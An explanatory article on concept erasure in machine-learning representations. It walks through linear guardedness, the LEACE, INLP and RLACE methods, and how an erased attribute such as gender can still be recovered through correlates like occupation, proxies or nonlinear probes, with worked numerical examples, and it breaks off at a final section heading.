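# When an erased concept can still be predicted from correlated features: marginal and conditional measures of what survives

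## Concept erasure and the gender-and-occupation example

Concept erasure techniques remove one chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a machine-learning model computes about its input, while otherwise changing those numbers as little as possible. Researchers first developed them for language models and have since applied them to images, including medical scans. The attribute often remains predictable after the edit because the model still encodes features correlated with it. For example, a model that no longer encodes gender directly may still encode occupation, which helps in guessing gender because many occupations have more of one gender than the other. Whether such a guess counts as surviving information depends on the measure used.

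### Representations, probes and erasers

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, and uses that list for the rest of its computation. Researchers call the list a representation or an embedding, and picture it as a point, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces such a vector for a whole text, and a simple classifier can use these vectors alone to sort texts by tone or by their subject's profession. The individual coordinates have no labels, so researchers have to find out what a vector encodes by trying to predict something from it.

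A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from representations. They fit it on the vectors of texts whose labels they know, then test it on other labelled texts. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, which divides the space with a flat boundary. Nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks, can draw curved boundaries. A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the same label. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear probe on BERT vectors of short biographies predicted the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

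An eraser is a function that takes a representation E and returns an edited version, E′. It is fitted once, on examples with known values of the concept, and then applied to every vector without changing the model that produced them. Adversarial training, an older method, changes the model itself by training it against a probe. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried it, newly trained probes still predicted gender from the resulting vectors with more than 99% accuracy. An eraser has to meet two requirements: E′ should no longer predict the concept, and it should otherwise stay close to E. Replacing every vector with zeros would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would also remove all the other information in E.

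Fairness was an early motive for concept erasure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted hiring and loan decisions that do not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Their method inserts an eraser just before the last layer of a trained network and retrains only that layer on the edited vectors, so that the final decision has no linear access to the attribute. They wrote that such a classifier tends to score better on the usual fairness metrics, but cautioned that the method does not guarantee it.

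Privacy is another reason to erase a concept. Hospitals that want to pool data can share embeddings of X-ray images instead of the images themselves, which saves storage and computing. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a release of chest X-ray embeddings for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and therefore a past invasive treatment that the hospital never intended to disclose. The hospital can apply concept erasure to the embeddings before sharing them.

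Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. A probe can show that a model's vectors encode parts of speech, but the model might never use that information. If its performance drops sharply once the concept is erased, it probably did. This test is called amnesic probing. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) erased parts of speech at every layer of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one of Meta's language models, and its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24. The edit needs to be small because a heavy-handed eraser also damages other information, which makes the model look more dependent on the concept than it is.

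### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

Judging whether erasure worked requires a definition of "no longer predicts". *Null It Out* defines a set of vectors as guarded for a concept, relative to a class of probes, if no probe in the class does better than guessing the majority group. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) restated the idea in terms of information, as the amount by which the best probe in the class reduces uncertainty about the concept by using the vector. Linear guardedness is the case where the class consists of all linear probes. Belrose and colleagues require that no linear probe reach a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, where the loss is any penalty for wrong predictions that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the probe's output, as common losses are.

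They proved that E′ is linearly guarded if and only if the groups have the same mean vector. For a binary concept Z, such as Z=1 for women and Z=0 for men, this means that the average of E′ over the women equals the average over the men.

One direction of the proof shows that if the two groups have the same mean vector, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess. A linear probe only weights and adds, so its average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. When the means are equal, the probe's average output is the same for both groups, so its loss is at least that of guessing this one value for every point.

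For the other direction, suppose that no linear probe can beat the constant guess under the logistic loss, the standard loss for classifiers. Then the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero at the constant guess, since otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. If p is the share of women, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean vectors of women and men, these slopes form the vector −p(1−p)(m₁−m₀). Both groups have members, so this vector is zero only if m₁ = m₀. Some papers state the condition as zero covariance because p(1−p)(m₁−m₀) is also the covariance between E′ and Z.

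The theorem reduces a claim about infinitely many probes to a comparison of two averages. These averages come from the data used to fit the eraser, and He and colleagues point out that equality there does not automatically carry over to new data. The theorem also concerns only the population as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that an entire dataset of biographies can be guarded for gender while a probe still recovers gender among the nurses alone. Finally, the theorem covers only linear probes, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear ones.

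### LEACE, INLP and RLACE

The theorem leads directly to an eraser. LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure, is the function that makes the group means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

$$E' = E - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(E-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average vector over everybody, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula reads most easily from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the cloud of points on zero. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), a step that statisticians call whitening, stretches and squeezes the space until the cloud has the same spread in every direction. P then keeps only the part of the vector that lies along one direction, the line that joins the two group means in the whitened space. Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the last step subtracts the result from the original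 vector. (If the cloud is perfectly flat in some direction, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

For a binary concept, LEACE subtracts from each vector a component along the line between the two original group means. The length of this component is proportional to the difference between the best least-squares prediction of gender from that vector and the average prediction. A biography with a strongly female prediction therefore moves far in the male direction, a neutral one hardly moves, and afterwards the two means coincide. Belrose and colleagues showed that, among all erasers that consist of a linear map plus a shift, LEACE has the smallest mean squared change, however one weights the directions of the space in measuring that change. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which drop each point straight onto the remaining space. These generally move points further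 than necessary, because guardedness determines only which direction must be removed, not where the points land.

Two earlier methods use training to find the directions that encode the concept. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe for the concept, then removes each vector's component along the direction the probe uses, so that probe can no longer predict the concept. It repeats this with a new probe on the modified vectors until no probe does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on BERT representations of biographies.

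RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), from the 2022 paper by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, sets up a game between a linear predictor, trained to minimise its error on the concept, and an adversary that chooses a fixed number of directions to delete so as to maximise that error. The set of possible deletions is hard to search, so the method widens it to include all weighted averages of those deletions and updates the predictor and the adversary alternately in small steps.

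### The biographies

Each method's developers tested it on the same collection of biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, gathered them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, leaving 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 of professors down to 1,406 of rappers, with a median length of 72 words or word pieces. They inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns, and acknowledged that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. The task is to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. In their made-up example, a classifier must predict "nurse" from a text about a woman who graduated from Lehigh University and has worked in weight-loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

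The occupations are unevenly split by gender, with women making up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used only which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so a recruiter who relied on it would find a pool of surgeons that was 11.6% women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the texts, then tested whether classifiers could still predict gender. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender and trained on equal numbers of women and men in each, so that occupation could not be used to predict gender. The classifiers were still right 65.5% of the time using word occurrences and 68.2% using a neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most predictive. Newer models pick up more.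 *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained without the explicit gender words still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy, though without the same control for occupation. Editing the text is therefore not enough to remove gender, which is a reason to edit the representation instead.

On the BERT vectors of these biographies, RLACE reduced the accuracy of a linear gender probe from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% that a constant guess achieves, while the accuracy of occupation prediction fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. By this test, RLACE erased gender but kept occupation, which is itself evidence about gender. Someone who can tell from a vector that a person is a surgeon, and who knows the profession's gender make-up in this dataset, can guess that the person is a man and be right about 85% of the time.

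### A population of nurses and surgeons

The problem is easier to reason about with 28 occupations cut down to two and with round numbers. Take 1,000 people, half of them nurses and half surgeons:

| | Nurses (W=1) | Surgeons (W=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (Z=1) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Men (Z=0) | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The concept to erase, Z, is gender. The correlate, W, is occupation, a feature associated with gender that the user wants to keep. The strength of their association, β, is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It would be 0 if women and men were equally likely to be nurses, and 1 if every woman were a nurse and every man a surgeon.

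Accuracy is a clumsy measure of how well someone can tell the women from the men, because it depends on the threshold and on how common each group is. The 52.5% above, for example, is hard to interpret without the 53.5%. He et al. instead use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For any score that is supposed to run higher for women, such as a probe's output before it applies the threshold, AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn woman has a higher score than a randomly drawn man, with a tie counting as half. The toy population has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs. A score that places every woman above every man has an AUROC of 1, and a score that is the same for everybody has an AUROC of 0.5 because every pair is tied.

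A linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 for gender even when linear guardedness holds. Suppose a linear score gives all 500 women a 1, 375 of the men a 0 and the other 125 men a 4. Both groups average 1, so their means are equal, as guardedness requires. Yet the woman has the higher score in 187,500 of the 250,000 woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. He et al. point out this gap and explain why an ordinary check on the fitting data will not reveal it. A linear probe that reaches its optimum on that data under the logistic loss gives everyone the same output, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

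Suppose an eraser removes every direct sign of gender, such as pronouns and mentions of husbands, from the vectors of these 1,000 people but leaves occupation readable. Among the nurses, nothing in the vectors distinguishes the 400 women from the 100 men. Someone with the vectors can still read off each occupation, guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, and be right about 800 people. The eraser fails the equal-means condition, because a coordinate that is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons averages 0.8 among the women and 0.2 among the men, and a linear probe will find it. But a staff list with the names removed allows the same guesses with the same accuracy, without any embedding, so it is unclear whether guessing "woman" from "nurse" shows that the erasure failed.

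## The ways a concept can be recovered after erasure

A probe can recover gender from vectors after erasure in four ways. It can infer gender from a feature that was kept on purpose, such as guessing "woman" from the occupation "nurse". It can use an explicit signal that the eraser missed, such as a trace of the pronoun "she". It can use gender information in a form that the eraser did not cover, since a linear eraser gives no protection against nonlinear probes. Or it can use proxy features that nobody meant to keep, such as first names or a writing style more common among women. The probe's accuracy does not show which of these happened, but the remedy depends on it. A better eraser can remove traces of pronouns, but an eraser that keeps occupation will always keep whatever occupation reveals about gender.

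### Telling the routes apart

Three tests distinguish the ways a concept can be recovered. One swaps the explicit gender words in the text, another compares linear with nonlinear probes, and a third trains a probe within a single stratum, a group of people who share one value of the correlated feature, such as nurses.

| Route | Example | Test result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover explicit signal | A trace of "she" | Swapping "she" and "he" in the text changes the probe's output |
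| Form the eraser did not cover | Gender depends on a combination of two coordinates | Linear probes do no better than guessing, but a nonlinear probe does |
| Unintended proxy | Wording more common among women | The probe still works among nurses alone, and swapping pronouns changes nothing |
| Correlate | Occupation | The probe works on the whole population but not among nurses alone or surgeons alone |

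De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their occupation classifiers by removing each subject's first name, replacing every pronoun and title with the other gender's equivalent, and leaving the rest of the biography unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies when the classifier used word occurrences, 12.2% when it used averaged word vectors and 4.6% when it was a neural network. The same swap can test an eraser by running both versions of a text through the model and the eraser, then comparing the gender probe's outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cautioned that a swap does not show what a classifier would predict if the subject were of the other gender, because many other things in the biography would also differ. This limitation is useful for sorting the routes, because the swap changes the explicit words and leaves the proxies as they were.

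Everyone in a stratum has the same occupation, so a probe cannot use occupation to predict gender there. In the population of 1,000 nurses and surgeons, where the vectors contain nothing about gender except occupation, a probe's AUROC falls to 0.5 among the nurses. If 240 of the 400 female nurses but only 20 of the 100 male nurses describe themselves as "caring", and the vectors record the word, a probe can score everyone who uses it 1 and everyone else 0. Of the 40,000 pairs of a female and a male nurse, the woman scores higher in 19,200 and the two tie in 17,600, so the AUROC is 0.7. Swapping pronouns leaves this score unchanged, so the signal comes from an unintended proxy. A later section defines more exactly what a probe finds inside the strata, as conditional information.

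Comparing linear and nonlinear probes shows whether a surviving signal is linear or nonlinear, but not where it comes from. A neural network that beats a linear probe might be using a trace of "she", a style of wording or the occupation itself, so the swap and stratum tests need repeating with the nonlinear probe. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a larger probe or more training data might have found a signal.

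### Signal that a linear eraser leaves behind

Gender in speech recognition models is a fairly clean example of a concept that survives erasure in nonlinear form. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, studied Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two models that turn recorded speech into text. They applied LEACE at every layer in turn, so each layer received vectors with linear gender information already removed. Linear probes on these vectors performed close to chance, but a small neural network could still predict gender, especially in the early layers. In one of the two speech collections, 630 speakers each read ten prepared sentences aloud, so the words probably carry little information about gender and the network more likely picked up the voice.

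In the same experiment, linear probes on the outputs of the early layers recovered gender almost entirely, even though the inputs to those layers were linearly guarded. Krishnan and colleagues attributed this to the layers' nonlinear computation and large number of parameters. The last two layers did not restore gender in this way. Linear guardedness at one point in a network therefore does not ensure it at the next, unless only linear operations lie between them.

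### How a multiclass classifier can reveal a guarded concept

A linear classifier applied to guarded vectors can recover the concept if it chooses among more than two labels, contrary to what earlier work on linear erasure had assumed. A log-linear classifier computes one linear score per label, and these scores cannot separate groups with equal means any better than a linear probe can. But the classifier then picks the label with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues constructed an example in which this step recovers the concept.

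Suppose people are represented by two-dimensional vectors in four equally large clusters, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. A classifier with four labels has the weight vectors (1, 1) for A, (−1, 1) for B, (−1, −1) for C and (1, −1) for D. A person's score for a label is the dot product of their vector and the label's weight vector.

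| Cluster | Gender | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Women | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A |
| (−1, 1) | Men | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | B |
| (−1, −1) | Women | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
| (1, −1) | Men | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | D |

Each score averages 0 among both the women and the men, but the predicted label identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines gender. A second linear classifier whose only input is the predicted label can therefore predict everyone's gender correctly by giving positive weights to A and C and negative weights to B and D.

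Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version. If flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain people of only one gender, then some multiclass log-linear classifier has predicted labels that recover gender almost completely, however well the vectors are guarded linearly. Full independence would rule this out, because no processing of E′ can create information about Z that E′ lacks.

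With two labels, the prediction depends on whether one linear score exceeds a threshold. Any guess about gender from that prediction is also a thresholded linear score, so it cannot beat the best thresholded linear probe on the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to prove that a two-label classifier reveals no more about gender than the guarded vectors do. However, their proof assumes the vectors are guarded against thresholded probes, which equal means do not guarantee. For example, the earlier linear score has equal means and an AUROC of 0.75, but a threshold at 0.5 puts all 500 women and only 125 of the men on one side, so guessing gender from the result is right for 875 of the 1,000 people.

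They also tested both cases on BERT vectors of the biographies after applying RLACE. For 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions, classifiers trained to distinguish the two leaked little about gender. For the multiclass case, they trained the labelling classifier and the gender classifier together so that the labels would reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. These labels were not professions, and Ravfogel and colleagues cautioned that ordinary classifiers may not leak as much. Together, the two classifiers form a small neural network with four to eight hidden units, so the result is best read as nonlinear recovery.

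### What remains after removing the explicit words

Scrubbing, or deleting explicit gender words from a text, gives a rough idea of how much of the gender signal comes from the remaining words. *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports that two methods reduced bias in occupation prediction less on scrubbed biographies than on the originals, and suggests that scrubbing had probably already removed most of the information about race and gender.

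The RoBERTa result of Jourdan and colleagues suggests that much more remains. They replaced every first name on a list with "Sam" in the biographies and used a dictionary to substitute other gendered words. The model trained on this text predicted gender with 90% accuracy, compared with 99% for a model of the same design trained on the original text. Occupation cannot explain most of this, because guessing gender from occupation alone is right about 62% of the time. The dictionary may have missed some gendered words, so part of the 90% could come from leftover explicit signal. The figure also describes a model trained on edited text, not a probe on erased vectors. It shows how much a capable model can learn about gender without the obvious words, and so what an eraser has to deal with, but it does not measure any eraser's failure.

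The 90% is far above the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues reached, but their classifier could not use occupation, had only 42,000 training biographies, and was older and smaller. Without an experiment that changes one of these differences at a time, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from occupation and how much from RoBERTa's better use of subtle wording.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared scrubbing with the curtain that hides candidates at blind orchestra auditions. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also lay a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Classifiers likewise appear to rely more on indirect cues once the biographies are scrubbed. After scrubbing, the occupation classifier put more weight on the word "women" in every occupation, and the researchers saw similar shifts for other words that predict gender. They also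 plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlates with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

Deleting some of the correlated words does help. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that removing pronouns alone was not enough, and uses BERT's vectors for the whole vocabulary to choose 75 more words to delete. Training on the resulting text reduced bias in occupation prediction. Rebalancing the training data so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men made little difference.

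In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) measured how well a probe could compress a list of the subjects' genders using the model's vectors, where a value of about 1 means that the vectors do not help. Training RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies lowered compression from 4.12 to 1.70. Occupation alone cannot account for the remainder, because the test biographies had equal numbers of women and men in each profession. Rebalancing the training data by dropping examples left compression at 3.57, which was not a statistically significant change. Yet the model's predictions looked much fairer, as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the classifier's advantage for women fell from 0.76 to 0.32. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer, that correlation rose back to 0.70. Predictions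 that look unbiased are therefore poor evidence that a classifier's vectors no longer contain gender.

### Neighbouring words as proxies

The best-known demonstration of recovery through proxies uses word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and place words with similar uses close together. Early debiasing methods measured a word's gender bias by projecting its vector onto the direction from "she" to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two of these methods. Hard-Debiased removes the component along a gender direction from the existing vectors of words that are not gendered by definition. GN-GloVe trains new vectors with gender concentrated in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

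Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their projection before debiasing, leaving out words such as "mother" and "queen". They then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors. They clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without using the labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased or female-biased and correlated these counts with the word's original bias, once for the whole vocabulary and once for professions.

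| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | after | GN-GloVe: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

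For GN-GloVe, "before" refers to ordinary vectors trained on the same texts. Gonen and Goldberg also checked whether women's names, such as Amy and Joan, were still more strongly associated than men's names with family words over career words, arts words over mathematics words, and arts words over science words. All three associations remained statistically significant in both sets of vectors, although the arts-versus-science association was marginal for Hard-Debiased (p = 0.0467).

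Neighbours act as proxies because debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its position relative to other words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have the same stereotypical association. Anyone who knows the associations of a few nearby words can infer the associations of the others. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a classifier for job applications could do this without using an explicitly gendered word, by learning to prefer some stereotyped terms and extending the preference to similar ones.

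Their results show that a word's earlier stereotypical association can be recovered, which is a narrower claim than recovering a person's gender. The clustering and classification tests also used only the most strongly biased words. The debiasing methods targeted a single gender direction or coordinate, so some linear signal may have survived along other directions, and the classifier was nonlinear. How much each of these factors contributed to the 88.88% is unknown. An eraser that broke up a word's neighbourhood would also damage its meaning, since the vector for "nurse" is useful partly because it lies near "caregiver".

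### Cases that resist sorting

Some signals fit more than one route, and researchers have classified the same word differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues left "husband" in the text and listed it as a possible proxy for gender, while Orgad and colleagues counted "husband" and "wife" as explicit terms and deleted them. Both choices are defensible, because "husband" is more likely to appear in a woman's biography but does not by definition describe its subject. First names are also hard to classify. Both scrubbing protocols remove them as explicit indicators, although a name such as Sam is only weak evidence of gender.

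Gendered job titles combine an explicit gender signal with the correlate, occupation. An example biography of Bill Gates in De-Arteaga and colleagues' paper says that he held the position of "chairman", a word their scrubbing list does not cover. In the swap test, replacing "chairman" with "chairwoman" changes the gender and keeps the job, so an eraser could remove the explicit signal in the ending without losing the position. "Nurse" has no such counterpart. But if the occupation labels themselves distinguish "actor" from "actress", the correlate already contains the concept, and keeping the labels intact also keeps gender.

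A medical specialty can be either a correlate or an unintended proxy, depending on how finely the user defines occupation, which no test on the vectors can determine. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that men and women may specialise differently within an occupation, which might explain why their classifiers could still predict gender. If 60 of the 100 female surgeons in the example population work in paediatric surgery, compared with 80 of the 400 men, then knowing the specialty gives an AUROC of 0.7 among surgeons, as the word "caring" did among nurses. If the user meant to keep only the fact that someone is a surgeon, the specialty is an unintended proxy. If the user needs to match patients with the right surgeon, it is part of the correlate, and within paediatric surgery the AUROC falls to 0.5.

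Even a signal that is easy to name may be hard to isolate inside a model. Jourdan and colleagues split RoBERTa's vectors into 20 components and estimated how much each mattered for predicting gender and occupation. One component, which accounted for 32% of the importance for gender and 5% for occupation, responded to words such as "he" and "she". Another mattered for both (16% and 12%) and responded to biographies from professions with a lopsided gender balance, such as dietitians and software engineers. In DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the component that responded to pronouns also responded to terms from gender-imbalanced professions, so deleting it would remove some of the occupational signal correlated with gender along with the explicit gender signal.

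## How well the correlate alone predicts the concept

Comparing a probe's success on E′ with guessing gives a marginal measure of what survives erasure. This measure ignores every other variable, including occupation, so it also counts whatever occupation reveals about gender. The result is easier to interpret if we also know how well occupation alone predicts gender.

### Mutual information and usable information

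Mutual information is the broadest marginal measure. It is the amount by which seeing the vector reduces uncertainty about the concept:

$$I(E';Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid E')$$

The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a person's gender before seeing the vector E′, and H(Z|E′) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of women and men, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a vector that always determines gender has 1 bit of mutual information with it. Mutual information is zero exactly when E′ and Z are independent, in which case no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues began their formal account of guardedness with this condition, but needed a weaker one for erasers that only have to defeat linear probes.

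Mutual information also counts signals that nobody could use in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only what a chosen family of predictors V, such as all linear probes, can extract. They call it predictive V-information, and it is also known as usable information:

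$$I_{\mathcal V}(E'\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid E')$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid E')=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[E'](Z)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big]$$

Here f is a predictor that outputs a probability for each gender, and f[E′](Z) is the probability it assigns to the person's actual gender. The penalty, −log₂ of that probability, is 0 bits at 100%, 1 bit at 50%, and 2.32 bits at 20%. "Inf" stands for the lowest average penalty the family can achieve, and ∅ means the predictor receives no vector. Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative.

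Usable information equals mutual information when the family contains every possible predictor. Independence makes usable information zero for every family, but a zero for one family does not establish independence. In the earlier example with four clusters, linear probes extract 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Computation can increase usable information but never mutual information. After the four-label classifier replaces each vector with its quadrant label, a linear probe on the labels extracts the full bit.

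Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate from N examples approaches the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as long as the family is not too complex. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that computing usable information requires training only two models, one with the input and one without. For linear probes, the second model is unnecessary because the lowest loss without the vector is the entropy of the labels. Ravfogel and colleagues subtract the probe's loss from that entropy. If the loss is measured on new examples, this tends to underestimate usable information, since a trained probe is at most as good as the best one in its family.

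Both measures combine all four ways of recovering a concept. Suppose one eraser leaves only occupation in the vectors of the 1,000 nurses and surgeons. Another removes occupation but leaves a trace of the word "she" in the vectors of 400 of the 500 women and 100 of the 500 men, in the same proportions among nurses and surgeons. In both cases a probe is right about 800 people and the vectors carry 0.278 bits about gender, although only the trace is a failure of erasure, because the user wanted to keep occupation. If both signals survive, the total is 0.46 bits, less than twice 0.278, because they partly duplicate each other.

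### What occupation alone reveals

The label-only baseline measures how well someone could predict gender if they knew each person's occupation, and how many nurses and surgeons are women, but had no vectors. Its accuracy in the population of 1,000 is 80%, as calculated earlier. The best predictor gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 for nurses and 0.2 for surgeons. Its log loss is 0.322 bits for each of the 800 people who fit the pattern and 2.322 bits for each of the 200 who do not, or 0.722 bits on average. Occupation therefore supplies 0.278 of the 1 bit per person needed to know gender.

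The AUROC comes from scoring every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0, then comparing each woman with each man. The woman scores higher in the 160,000 pairs of a female nurse and a male surgeon, and the man scores higher in the 10,000 pairs of a female surgeon and a male nurse. The other 80,000 pairs tie. Counting each tie as half a win for the woman gives 200,000 out of 250,000, or 0.80.

The same calculation works for any population. Let π₁ be the share of women who are nurses and π₀ the share of men who are nurses. The woman has the higher score in a share π₁(1−π₀) of the pairs and the man in a share (1−π₁)π₀. Because ties count as half, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these shares:

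$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_0)-(1-\pi_1)\pi_0}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\pi_1-\pi_0}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2}$$

If β is negative, scoring surgeons above nurses reverses the sign, so the best AUROC from occupation alone is ½ + |β|/2. He and colleagues call this value the imputation ceiling.

Accuracy can miss an association that the other measures detect. A second population has 200 female and 300 male nurses, and 50 female and 450 male surgeons. A nurse is four times as likely as a surgeon to be a woman, but men are the majority in both occupations. The best guess is therefore "man" for everybody, and knowing the occupation does not improve accuracy.

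| Label-only baseline | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger group | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy using occupation | 80% | 75% |
| Association strength β | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AUROC using occupation | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Information from occupation | 0.278 of 1 bit | 0.091 of 0.811 bits |

### Imputation and attribute inference

Privacy researchers faced the same question when they studied attribute inference attacks, in which someone with part of a person's record and access to a model trained on that record tries to infer a missing sensitive value. Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in survey data from the known values, without access to such a model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much access to the model improves on imputation.

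"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" used 925,128 patient records from Texas hospitals and 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census. One neural network, trained on 50,000 of the hospital records, predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Another, trained on 50,000 of the census records, predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. The attacks filled in each possible value of the missing attribute and compared the network's outputs. In several settings, most of them did worse than always guessing the most common value. The best attack combined the network's confidence with imputation.

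| Accuracy | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospitals: gender | Hospitals: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Best attack on the model | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Jayaraman and Evans concluded that attacks like these, which use only a model's outputs, posed little risk beyond imputation in these settings. They then gave the attacker the harder, more realistic task of picking the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. About 28% of the patients in the data were Hispanic. They also varied how many complete records the attacker had from the same population, and added an attack that averages the internal activations of the ten neurons most correlated with being Hispanic.

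| Share of the 100 who were Hispanic | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Best attack on the outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack on the activations | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the three methods' results were within each other's margins of error. With 50, imputation did no better than picking patients at random, but the attack on the activations was still right half the time. The network had learned how ethnicity relates to the other attributes, which gave the attacker missing information about the population. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record on the model, did not remove this risk because the attack uses patterns in the population.

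The label-only baseline therefore depends on what the attacker knows. The 80% baseline for nurses and surgeons applies to an attacker who knows that most nurses in this population are women. A probe learns this from its labelled training examples, so a fair comparison estimates the baseline from the same number of examples. For an attacker without that knowledge, a baseline computed from the full data is too high and makes the release look safer than it is.

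### Why a useful representation reveals what its label reveals

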